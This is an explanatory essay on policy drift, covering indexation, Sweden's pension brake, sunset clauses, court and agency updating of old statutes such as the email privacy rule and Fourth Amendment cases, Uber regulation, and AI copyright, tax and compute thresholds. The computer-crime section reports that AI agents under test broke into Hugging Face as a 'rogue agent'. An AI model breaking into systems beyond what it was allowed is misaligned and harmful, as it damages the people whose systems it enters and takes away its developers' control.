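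The test also measures the effects of legislative inaction in general, not of drift alone. When Congress passes few laws in a year, it leaves old rules without updates, but it also creates few new programmes. The top 1% share would hardly respond to the decline of the minimum wage, and it leaves out taxes and transfers, where drift in social policy would mostly appear.

Grant and Lebo (2016) criticized the statistical method itself in *Error Correction Methods with Political Time Series*, arguing that political scientists often use this kind of model on series that behave too differently over time for the results to mean much. In reply, Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016) re-examined two of the criticized articles and defended the articles' findings. The 2014 article was not one of those two, so the exchange does not settle whether its result holds.

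Economists also dispute how much income inequality has risen. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, Auten and Splinter (2024) adjusted tax data for changes in tax law, changes in households and missing sources of income. They found that top income shares are lower, and have risen less since 1980, than earlier studies of tax data had shown, and that top shares after taxes and transfers have changed little. The economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman reject several of these adjustments. If Auten and Splinter are even partly right, there is a smaller increase in inequality for gridlock to explain.

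A fresh test would be fairly easy to run, because almost twenty years of data have accumulated since 2006. Until someone runs it, the study offers modest support for the claim that inaction tends to push outcomes in a particular direction. Particular bills provide more direct evidence. Kelly describes a report by Emily Divito of the Roosevelt Institute on bills about workers' power or corporate influence that have won at least 50 Senate votes since 1947 but fallen short of 60. Divito judged that nine would probably have become law if the Senate had passed them, and that eight of those would have expanded workers' rights or limited corporate power. She looked only at bills on those subjects, so her list can't show whom the filibuster favours in general.

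### Rules that update themselves

Galvin and Hacker say policymakers try so hard to include indexation because updates are difficult to pass, and indexation lets them try to pass all the future ones at once. In *Automatic Government* (1988), the political scientist Kent Weaver found this puzzling, because a politician who indexes a benefit gives up the chance to vote for popular increases. Part of his answer was that indexation also spares politicians from unpopular decisions and can hold spending down. Before Congress indexed Social Security in 1972, it had been voting for increases larger than inflation, often shortly before elections, and some conservatives hoped a formula would restrain Congress.

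It did the opposite at first, because the formula mistakenly counted inflation twice for people who had not yet retired. A new retiree's pension depended on her past wages, which rise with inflation, multiplied by percentages that the 1972 law also raised with inflation. This does little harm when wages grow much faster than prices, as they did in the 1960s. But in the 1970s prices rose sharply and real wages stagnated, and new pensions grew so fast relative to pay that they threatened the programme's finances. Congress corrected the formula in 1977.

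Congress has mostly left the formula alone since then, even when its results were unwelcome. In 1983, when the fund was close to running out, Congress postponed that year's increase by six months, which saved money permanently. Pensioners got no increase in 2010 or 2011 because prices had fallen. President Obama proposed a one-off payment of $250, but Congress did not approve it.

Other automatic rules have fared worse. Under a 1989 law, members of Congress get a yearly pay adjustment unless they vote to refuse it. They last accepted one in January 2009, when their salary rose to $174,000, and they have refused every adjustment since. If the salary had kept up with inflation, it would be about $270,000. The formula is still in the law, but members can vote against their own pay rise without risking their seats.

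Medicare's payments to doctors are a more serious example. A 1997 law tied growth in this spending to economic growth and required fee cuts if spending exceeded the target. Fees fell by about 5% in 2002. Congress then passed 17 laws to prevent further cuts. The formula carried the missed cuts forward, so the next scheduled cut eventually exceeded 20%. For more than a decade, fees depended on emergency legislation, even though the formula was supposed to adjust them automatically. Congress repealed the formula in 2015.

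Some legislatures write exceptions into self-adjusting rules. New York was due to start tying its minimum wage to prices in 2027, but the law withholds an increase if prices fall or the job market weakens by set amounts. IBTimes UK reports that this safeguard prevented the January increase, which would have been the state's first automatic adjustment.

These cases suggest that indexation is most likely to last when it protects an organised group from a loss. Pensioners defend their formula, but doctors fought theirs because it cut their income, and members of Congress have few allies in defending their own pay. With a formula, legislators don't need to reach a new agreement each year, but they can still pass a law to override it.

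### Sweden's pension brake

Sweden went further than indexing to prices. In its reformed public pension system, workers' contributions pay for current pensions, and each worker builds up a balance on paper, which grows with average incomes. If the population ages or employment falls, the system can end up owing more than it can pay. A 2001 law deals with this through automatic balancing, which Swedes call the brake.

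Each year the authorities divide the system's assets (its reserve funds plus an estimate of the value of future contributions) by its pension liabilities. If the result is below 1, the brake slows the growth of both accounts and pensions. For example, if assets are 98% of liabilities and average incomes rise by 3%, the brake multiplies the index by 0.98, so it rises by about 0.9% instead of 3%. Pensions already being paid grow by the index's growth minus 1.6%, because new retirees receive part of their expected future growth in advance. A pension that would have risen by about 1.4% therefore falls by about 0.6%.

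The financial crisis of 2008 triggered the brake for the first time. Before the first cut took effect, the parties that had designed the system agreed to value the reserve funds at a three-year average, which made the cut smaller and spread the rest over later years. Pensions still fell by about 3% in 2010 and more than 4% in 2011, and the government cut pensioners' taxes to soften the effect. When the system's finances recovered, the same mechanism restored the lost growth, and balancing ended in 2018.

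Swedish politicians adjusted the formula the first time it required cuts, but they kept it, even though a majority in a single chamber could have suspended the brake. A likely reason is that the main parties of left and right had negotiated the reform together, and none of them could blame the others for the cuts. There was no such agreement on American doctors' fees. Sweden did well by the test of control used here, because the formula revealed the imbalance and the correction came within two years and lasted.

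### Laws that expire

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, but it does not update the law. Inaction therefore ends the law, which gives its opponents the advantage that its defenders usually have. Wicksell's scheme for public spending worked on the same principle.

Opponents of a law can sometimes use its expiry date to end it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because its supporters could not pass a renewal. But letting a law expire can also be too unpopular for politicians to allow. The tax cuts of 2001 were due to end after 2010, which lowered their official cost. Few politicians wanted to be responsible for a general tax increase during a weak recovery, so Congress extended the cuts for two years and then made most of them permanent.

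Renewing a rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone will update it. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. A formula selected them by their voting tests and by voter registration and turnout in elections between 1964 and 1972. These provisions were temporary. In 2006, after holding hearings and compiling a long record, Congress renewed them for 25 years by a nearly unanimous vote (98 to 0 in the Senate) but left the formula, their most outdated part, unchanged. New criteria would have meant arguing about which states to add and which to release. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck the formula down because it no longer reflected current conditions.

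### What a formula can't follow

An automatic rule adjusts to the variable its drafters chose. The 1972 Social Security formula failed because prices and wages, both familiar variables, moved together in an unfamiliar way. Automatic rules have even more difficulty with a completely new kind of change. Indexing the federal minimum wage would have protected it from inflation since 2009, but it would not help a driver who works through an app as an independent contractor, because the law covers only employees. The Roosevelt Institute gives a similar example from finance. Rules that had kept banking fairly stable did not account for credit default swaps, a form of insurance against borrowers' failure to pay, and no index could have extended the rules to cover them.

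The compute thresholds in recent AI laws have the same weakness. A formula could raise the threshold every year as computing gets cheaper, but it could not account for developers finding ways to build dangerous systems with less computation.

Sweden's brake is more sophisticated than most formulas because it responds to wages, employment, lifespans and investment returns. But it also depends on wages remaining a large part of national income, since contributions are a share of earnings from work. If AI shifted much of that income from wages to profits, contributions would fall and the brake would cut pensions until the system balanced again. The accounts would look sound, but pensioners would receive a shrinking share of national income even as the country grew richer. Only a new decision, such as taxing profits to fund pensions, could prevent that.

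## The legal record when technology overtakes a statute

When a new technology overtakes a statute and the legislature doesn't act, judges may reinterpret the old text, agencies may apply it to new problems, or companies may decide how to behave. American law has a long record of all three, and of firms that did well while the law remained unsettled.

### Should judges revise old statutes?

In his 1982 book *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes*, Guido Calabresi, then a Yale law professor and later a federal judge, argued that judges should be open about getting around outdated statutes. Judges once made most American private law case by case and could revise it as conditions changed. In the twentieth century, legislatures replaced much of it with statutes, which judges are supposed to apply as written. A statute that no majority would pass today can last for decades because nobody can assemble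 the votes to repeal it. Calabresi thought judges were already getting around such statutes by straining their words or stretching the Constitution.

Under his proposal, a judge would ask whether an old statute still fit the newer laws and court decisions around it. If it didn't, and she doubted that a current majority supported it, she could revise it, or threaten to revise it unless the legislature reconsidered. The legislature could always pass the statute again. Neely (1982), in *Obsolete Statutes, Structural Due Process, and the Power of Courts*, a review of the book, called this a power to demand "a second legislative look".

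In the landfill example, a judge might find that a fee of $50 a truck no longer fits a body of law that charges for waste by weight, and set the fee at $10 a tonne. The upper chamber, which wants $2, would then need the lower chamber and the governor to agree to a cut, and they would refuse. So by choosing the default, the judge decides which veto player wins.

That is also the main democratic objection. An old law binds people until a new majority repeals it, and a judge's guess about what today's legislators would prefer is no substitute for their vote. An old statute may survive because enough people still quietly support it, and a judge who dislikes it will find it easy to believe that they don't.

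Calabresi replied that the legislature still has the final say, but a gridlocked legislature can't exercise it. When the Supreme Court struck down the outdated formula in the Voting Rights Act in 2013, it said Congress could write a new one. Legal scholars noticed that this closely resembled Calabresi's idea. Thirteen years later Congress has not written one, so no formula is in force.

### The 180-day line

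The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 governs when American investigators can read stored messages. Investigators need a search warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause, to read an email that a provider has held for 180 days or less. The Act lets them use a subpoena or a court order for older messages, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Would Protect Archived Emails from Warrantless Searches* (2026) explains. A prosecutor can usually issue a subpoena without asking a judge, and the court order requires less evidence than a warrant.

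This distinction made sense in 1986, when a gigabyte of disk space cost tens of thousands of dollars. Email providers typically held a message only until the customer dialled in and downloaded it. A message left uncollected for six months looked abandoned, and the Act treats it as abandoned, as Reason, a libertarian magazine, notes. People kept anything they wanted to save on their own computers, which the police needed a warrant to search.

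Then storage became cheap. In 2004 Google launched Gmail, which gave each user a free gigabyte, hundreds of times what its main rivals offered, and people stopped deleting their mail. Someone who receives 20 messages a day and keeps them all has 73,000 after ten years. Only the latest 3,600, about 5%, are recent enough for the Act to require a warrant. In 1986, the Act required a warrant for everything a provider held for a customer who downloaded her mail every week. Congress had not changed the 180-day cutoff, but it now left most of a person's mail with the weaker protection.

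In 2013 a Senate committee approved a bill to require warrants for all email, and the Justice Department told Congress that it saw no principled reason to treat older messages differently. In April 2016 Fortune (2016) described a similar bill, the Email Privacy Act, as likely to become law, and the House of Representatives soon passed it 419 to 0.

The bill died in the Senate. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which can't obtain criminal warrants, wanted its own way to get emails from providers. Senator John Cornyn wanted the bill to let the FBI collect records of people's internet use without a court order. The sponsors withdrew the bill rather than accept such changes. The House passed it again in 2017, and Reason's *Will Your Old Emails Finally Get Fourth Amendment Protections?* correctly identified the Senate as the remaining barrier.

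Hardly anyone defended the 180-day line, so the simple pivot model explains this episode poorly. The episode looks more like the bargaining over decay that Callander and Martin describe, in which one side demands a concession in return for a repair that everyone wants.

### What a court and a few companies did instead

By then, judges had dealt with part of the problem. In 2005, federal investigators who suspected the businessman Steven Warshak of fraud used a subpoena and a court order under the 1986 Act to get about 27,000 of his emails from his provider. They didn't tell him for more than a year. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their email, as they do in letters and phone calls. Investigators therefore needed a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, even if the Act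 didn't require one.

The ruling bound courts in only four states. But by 2013 Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook were following it nationwide, refusing to hand over the contents of messages without a warrant. For most Americans, the result was close to what the reform bills would have achieved, which may have made those bills less urgent.

The 180-day rule was still in the statute in the summer of 2026. Members of both parties introduced another *Email Privacy Act* (2026) in the House in May. *Lee Cosponsors Bipartisan Email Privacy Act to Protect Americans from Warrantless Searches* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office, announced a Senate version that would end "the outdated 180-day rule". BillTrack50's *Email Privacy Act* (2026) listed the Senate bill as still in committee in July. A broader surveillance bill from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act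 of 2026*, contains the same reform.

*Warshak* and the companies' policies leave gaps that a statute could close. A paper that Lawfare published for the Act's fortieth anniversary proposes letting defendants exclude messages from evidence if investigators obtained them in violation of the Act, and giving providers an explicit right to challenge surveillance orders. Neither the ruling nor the policies could add these provisions to the Act. A company can also change its policy at any time.

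### Restoring the old balance

*Warshak* fits a pattern that the law professor Orin Kerr found in a century of rulings on police searches. *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) argues that courts tighten the rules when technology makes evidence much easier for the government to get, and loosen them when it makes evidence harder to get. On this account, courts aim to "restore the status quo ante level of government power" (quoted in *Equilibrium Adjustment and Second Amendment Doctrine*, Duke Center for Firearms Law, 2020). Cars helped criminals get away, so in 1925 the Supreme Court let police with probable cause search a car without a warrant. Wiretaps let police listen to conversations from a distance, so in 1967 the Court began to require warrants for them.

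Equilibrium-adjustment is a deliberate correction for drift. The text of the Fourth Amendment has stayed the same since 1791, but the amount that police can learn about people has changed. Judges alter the legal rules to bring that amount back to roughly where it was. Kerr thinks the method also has practical advantages, since judges who disagree about the amendment's purpose can still agree that a new device has upset the existing balance.

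*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) tested the theory. Police investigating a string of robberies obtained records of the cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records contained an average of 101 location points a day. The police did not get a warrant because the 1986 Act, as Congress amended it in 1994, required only a court order.

In an invented example, following a suspect by car costs $200 an hour, so a week of constant surveillance costs $33,600 and police do it only in serious cases. If a phone company supplies the same week's movements for $100, police can follow 336 people for the same money. The Court held, by five votes to four, that police need a warrant for a week or more of these records. It reasoned, much as Kerr had, that following someone for a long time had once been so difficult and costly that police rarely did it, and people had come to expect that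 privacy.

Kerr says in Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* that *Carpenter* and a 2014 case on searching phones have made equilibrium-adjustment "the Supreme Court's adopted methodology". The Court's language supports him, but judges tightened the rules on police searches in both cases, so the two cases can't show that judges also loosen those rules when technology helps criminals.

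Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objected that Kerr's theory doesn't easily explain many of the Court's cases or help with the hardest ones. Aircraft fit the theory poorly, because they let police look into fenced gardens, yet the Court allowed this without a warrant in 1986. In *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, Kerr restated his claim as one about "much" of the law. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since any case that doesn't fit can be counted as part of the rest.

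Critics also ask who decides where the balance was. The lawyer Scott Greenfield, whom Blackman (2011) quotes in *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr's new article*, complained that equilibrium is whatever "a very select group" of judges sees it as. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point about "reasonable expectations of privacy" in 2026, arguing that judges are poorly equipped to find out what most Americans expect and have no authority to decide what people should expect. The baseline problem recurs here because nobody recorded how much privacy people had in 1791, whereas the price of dumping a tonne of waste in 1985 is on record.

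### An answer ten years later

In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court returned to phone location data in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been near the bank. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court held that obtaining even two hours of this data is a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that new technology "should not transform" what people had reasonably thought they could keep from the government. She also described emails on Google's servers as something users reasonably regard as their own, which supports *Warshak*, decided sixteen years earlier.

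Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location data onto users' own devices and said it could no longer answer such warrants. By the time the Court ruled on the practice, ten years after the first of these warrants, the company that received most of them had already ended it. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, called the procedure "now-obsolete". The ruling still matters because many other apps collect location data, as the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out. But the Court didn't decide whether this geofence warrant was valid, and lower courts will need more time to settle that.

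Kerr thinks some delay is necessary because judges who rule early may misunderstand a technology or write a rule that soon stops fitting it. This argument is sound if the technology settles down, but if it keeps changing faster than cases reach the Supreme Court, waiting won't help, because each ruling will concern a practice people have already replaced.

Alito also argued that legislatures should take the lead on new investigative methods. Legislatures have sometimes acted faster than the courts. The Court held in 1976 that people have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank records, and Congress gave those records some protection two years later. The 1976 ruling still stands, though cards and online payments have since made bank records far more revealing. Alito noted that the records can now show which doctors a person visits and which causes she supports.

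Defendants who win these cases rarely benefit, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under the law as it then stood. Warshak and Carpenter both won on the constitutional question, but neither got the evidence excluded, and the UNC analysis predicts the same for Chatrie. Defendants therefore have little reason to spend years on a constitutional argument, although courts can't update the rules unless someone brings one.

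### Agencies and old statutes

Agencies can also apply an old statute to a new problem on their own initiative. The Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 prohibited dumping refuse in navigable waters, and for two-thirds of a century, according to the legal review site Jotwell, officials used it to keep shipping lanes clear. In the 1960s the government began to use it against industrial pollution. In the terms used here, this was conversion, and it made up for drift by applying the old law to a problem that Congress had not yet addressed.

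Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, argued that such cases would become more common as polarisation made it harder for Congress to update regulatory laws. Agencies then have to judge how well an old statute fits a new problem. Freeman and Spence studied how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled climate change and how federal energy regulators handled new electricity markets. They concluded that agencies are better placed than courts to make these judgements, because agencies have more expertise and answer to a president and to congressional committees that control their budgets.

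Fixed numbers make a statute easy to understand but hard for an agency to update. The Clean Air Act requires permits for large sources of pollution, and defines "large" as emitting 100 or 250 tons a year. That works for soot or sulphur. But an ordinary office building can emit that much carbon dioxide, and the EPA calculated that applying the threshold to greenhouse gases would raise the number of construction permits from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. It tried to use a threshold of 100,000 tons instead, but in 2014 the Supreme Court held that an agency can't rewrite a clear number in a statute. *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?* (Wallach 2013) had warned of such mismatches.

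### Two rulings that narrowed the route

Wallach also found that courts were more sympathetic to a new reading of an old law when Congress had shown that it couldn't legislate on the subject. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court took almost the opposite view. The EPA had used a 1970 provision to write a plan that would have moved electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Court held that an agency claiming a power of such economic and political importance needs clear authorisation from Congress. It treated Congress's repeated refusal to pass similar programmes as a reason to doubt that the EPA had the power.

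*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) went further and overruled the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Gluck et al. observe in *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* that the doctrine had the side effect of building room for agency action into statutes. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still explicitly grant agencies discretion, but a lawyer in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* warned that a general power to make rules won't be enough. Legislators can write new laws with this in mind, but old laws are no easier to amend than before.

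There are serious arguments for both rulings. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and an agency doesn't acquire that power because Congress is deadlocked. Congress may also have deliberately chosen not to legislate. Flexible readings of a statute can also be unstable. Federal regulators changed their minds several times about whether broadband was a telecommunications service, usually after a change of president, and Gorsuch argued that such reversals left people unable to plan. But Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* reports a study by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack that found agencies rarely reversed an interpretation once a court had upheld it under *Chevron*, so broadband seems to have been unusual.

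The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) welcomes *Loper Bright* for correcting "the drift of agencies" beyond their authority. The ruling may well reduce this bureaucratic drift. But if agencies can't stretch old laws to cover new problems, more policy drift will go uncorrected unless Congress acts.

### What has happened since

In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) studied how judges have applied the Loper Bright decision. Their organisation, the Center for Progressive Reform, which generally favours regulation, summarises the results in *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*. In 91 federal decisions from roughly the first 14 months after the ruling, agencies won 57% of the time, and judges had not settled on a common method. For comparison, *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* found that appeals courts upheld 71% of 1,558 agency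 interpretations between 2003 and 2013.

A fall of 14 points is plausible. Under the old doctrine, agencies' win rate was nearly 25 points lower when courts didn't defer to them, which implies that they won a little over half of those cases, close to the new figure. But with 91 decisions, chance alone could move the result by about ten points either way, and the two studies cover different courts and periods.

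Justice Department lawyers see less change. One told a tax conference that agencies' win rates were "pretty consistent". Another said that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies, according to *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026). A 57% win rate also means that agencies mostly win, so the two sides disagree more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves.

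Win rates are a poor guide anyway. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published cases, warns that simple inferences from them can be wrong for many reasons. People may bring weaker challenges because they expect more sympathy from judges, and agencies may write more cautious rules. An agency's defeat may also preserve regulation if the agency was trying to weaken it. For drift, the most important effect would be the rules that agencies never propose because they expect to lose, and a study of court decisions can't count those.

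### Ride-hailing and the value of delay

Delay can also be profitable. When Uber began offering rides through a phone app, most cities had rules that limited who could drive a taxi and what they could charge. Uber argued that these rules didn't apply to it because it was a technology company.

When Uber arrived in 2011, New York capped its yellow taxis at about 13,600, but the cap didn't cover cars that passengers booked by app. In 2015 the mayor proposed limiting the growth of these services, but dropped the plan after Uber campaigned against it. The city had about 63,000 for-hire vehicles then, and more than 100,000 in 2018, when the city council paused new licences. The pause left existing vehicles on the road, so most of the growth since 2015 remained.

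The political scientist Kathleen Thelen compared how rich democracies responded. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, found three different outcomes:

| Country | Response |
|---|---|
| United States | Most cities accommodated Uber and relaxed their rules |
| Germany | Courts and taxi associations stopped its service with unlicensed drivers |
| Sweden | Uber had to give up unlicensed drivers, and the state adapted its taxi and tax rules |

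Thelen traces these differences to the issue each country fought over, which determined who joined the fight. Americans argued mainly about consumer choice, Germans about fair competition with licensed taxis, and Swedes about whether drivers paid their taxes. She also said, in a lecture reported by STIAS (2019), a South African research institute, that countries have to act quickly, because once Uber has a large and loyal customer base, "no politician wants to be the one to take away consumer accessibility". This is policy feedback, as with the employers' lobby that grew up around the 1974 pensions law.

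Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, describe an American pattern in which Uber first successfully ignored the taxi rules and politicians then wrote separate rules for it, leaving two sets of rules for similar services.

Mazur and Serafin (2022), in *Stalling the State*, concluded that Uber grew quickly in Poland by slowing the state down, with help from some officials. They disagree with the common explanation that technology moves too fast for the state. Uber arrived in Warsaw in 2014, and a law requiring its drivers to hold licences took effect in 2020. Part of this delay was in enforcing existing rules, and only the delay in adopting new ones is policy drift. If Mazur and Serafin are right, faster drafting wouldn't help much, because a firm that profits from delay would put more effort into causing it.

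Their conclusion doesn't hold everywhere. *Platforms´ regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe* (Drapalova and Wegrich, 2024) found that platforms disrupt local rules less than people believe, and that some governments enforce their rules or ban firms that ignore them. *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022) found that Uber adapted to local rules in New York, Madrid and Berlin while continuing to challenge them. Governments kept more control where the rules were clear and organised groups were willing to insist on them early.

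### How long the substitutes take, and what they miss

The dates in these cases give a rough idea of how long each response took. As with the social policy cases, other starting points would be reasonable.

| Change | Starting point | First major response | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep years of email online | Gmail, 2004 | Appeals court, 2010 | 6 |
| Ride-hailing in Poland | Uber in Warsaw, 2014 | National law, 2020 | 6 |
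| Ride-hailing in New York | Uber's arrival, 2011 | City council, 2018 | 7 |
| Police use of phone-tower records | Carpenter's arrest, 2011 | Supreme Court, 2018 | 7 |
| Geofence warrants | First warrant, 2016 | Supreme Court, 2026 | 10 |
| Greenhouse gases from cars | Petition to the EPA, 1999 | EPA standards, 2010 | 11 |

These waits of 6 to 11 years are shorter than most in American social policy, which ran from 17 years to more than 40. Courts and agencies need fewer people to agree, and some of the responses were only partial. But most of these technologies changed a great deal in less than a decade.

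Courts act only when someone brings a case, and Warshak couldn't challenge the search of his emails until he learned of it. Drift that spreads a small loss over millions of people may never produce a plaintiff. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* don't limit what a company does with the location data it collects.

Judges and agencies are also much better at reinterpreting words than at changing numbers or creating programmes. They could decide that an email is like a letter, or that industrial waste is refuse, because the law's wording allowed it. But they can't interpret a federal minimum wage of $7.25 as a higher figure, however far prices rise.

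## How rules have fared against AI so far

AI is now testing both rules that judges can reinterpret and rules with fixed numbers that judges cannot change. The results are easy to misread because people say "the law is falling behind AI" about three different situations.

Policy drift occurs when AI changes the effect of an existing rule. In a second case, there is no rule to drift. No American statute required developers of powerful AI models to publish a safety plan until California's law on those models took effect in January 2026. In a third case, someone with authority withdraws or postpones a rule. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

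A government that repeals a rule is exercising control over the outcome, and voters know whom to blame. A missing rule may mean that legislators couldn't agree, or that they preferred not to regulate. Drift is harder to spot because it can happen when a government thinks it has already dealt with the problem.

### Copyright and the training of models

American copyright law lets people copy protected work without permission if the use is "fair". The Copyright Act of 1976 gives judges four factors to weigh, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Typical disputes used to be about parodies, photocopies and search engines. Then AI companies copied millions of books and web pages to train their models. The four factors stayed the same, but the legality of far more copying now depended on them.

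Trial judges have disagreed about whether using copyrighted work to train AI is fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal judge rejected the fair use defence of a company that had used a legal publisher's material to build a rival research tool. Four months later, two judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies within days of each other, for reasons that are hard to reconcile. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta only because the writers suing it offered weak evidence. He thought training without permission would often be illegal.

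Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about competition. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces new competitors for existing authors. Chhabria replied that a model lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time, so it could flood the market as schoolchildren could not. His argument is about scale, much like the Supreme Court's reasoning on phone records in *Carpenter*.

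These rulings came about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, faster than the 6 to 11 years that courts and agencies took with earlier technologies. But by then the companies had already trained their models. Anthropic settled the claims about pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept the models.

Europe's 2019 copyright directive is newer. It allows automated analysis of text and data unless the owner opts out, but legislators finished it before anyone was selling chatbots trained on most of the web. The EU's AI Act later required developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. In August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties, wrote to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary, according to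 Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A summary can help authors find out whether a company used their work, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have paid for it.

### Taxes on work

Tax systems could drift a long way without anyone changing a rate. In the United States, income and payroll taxes on individuals raise more than four fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages.

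Suppose an American company employs someone at $80,000 a year. Payroll taxes take about $12,000, and her federal income tax is about $9,000, so the government collects $21,000. The company then replaces her with an AI service that costs $50,000. After counting its share of payroll tax, it saves about $36,000, which it keeps as profit and on which it pays corporate tax at 21%, or about $7,600. If the seller of the service makes a profit of $10,000, it pays another $2,100. The government now collects less than $10,000. (The prices are invented, and the example leaves out taxes on the seller's suppliers and on whatever the worker does next.)

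In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood describe two stages. In the first, AI displaces human labour, and governments can move from taxing wages to taxing what people buy. In the second, AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it, such as computing equipment. People's purchases then become too small a tax base too, and governments would have to tax the AI systems themselves.

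Korinek and Lockwood project what would happen if machines could do nearly all valuable work, and they don't report a fall in revenue that has already occurred. The effect on the worker's tax bill in the example is simple arithmetic, but the effect on a country's revenue depends on how many workers AI replaces and whether they find other jobs at similar pay.

If AI did reduce revenue from wage taxes, governments would probably notice, because they count their revenue every month, but they would find it harder to agree on a replacement. Those who would lose from a tax on consumption or on AI companies would have reason to resist it, and by then the companies would have more money to fight it. A legislature could agree more easily now on a tax that rises only if the wage share of national income falls, because it is still unclear who would pay it. The same reasoning supports delegating early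 in Callander and Krehbiel's model.

### Computer crime

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, dates largely from 1986. It punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) attributes the break-in to a "rogue agent".

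If a person tells an AI agent to break into a computer, existing hacking law works as well as before. It is less clear whether the law applies when nobody gave that instruction, because a prosecutor has to show that someone intended the break-in. If courts decided that no one did, AI would have weakened the law even though its text stayed the same. Courts might instead find the necessary intent in a developer's decision to run an agent it knew to be dangerous. They have not yet settled the question, so it is too early to call this drift.

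### Counting operations

Legislators have also written rules specifically for AI. The most important use a compute threshold, which applies legal duties to any model trained with more than a fixed number of basic arithmetic operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets it ten times higher, at 10²⁶, as Biden's executive order did.

Legislators chose computation because it is easy to measure and developers know it in advance, while nobody has a reliable test for how dangerous a model is. Models trained with more computation also tend to be more capable.

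Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't free its developer from these duties.

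When EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, it separated a handful of leading models from the rest. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year, had used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in training, so the threshold was about a fifth of the maximum. Grok-3, which xAI released 14 months later, in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10²⁶, so the threshold was by then about a fiftieth of the largest training run.

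### How many models cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They did it in three steps:

1. They projected the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year.
2. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027.
3. They divided that amount among large and small models in the proportions they had found in data from 2017 to 2023.

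They ran this calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and about how much of the computation the largest model would use. The table gives their median forecasts, followed in brackets by the range that contained 90% of the results. The 2023 figures are counts of real models.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
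|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (observed) | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

If the median forecast for 2026 is right, the EU's compute threshold now covers about 19 times as many models as it did when negotiators chose it. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a separate projection by Epoch AI, estimated that around 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ floating-point operations of training compute by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80. It projected more than 200 by 2030.

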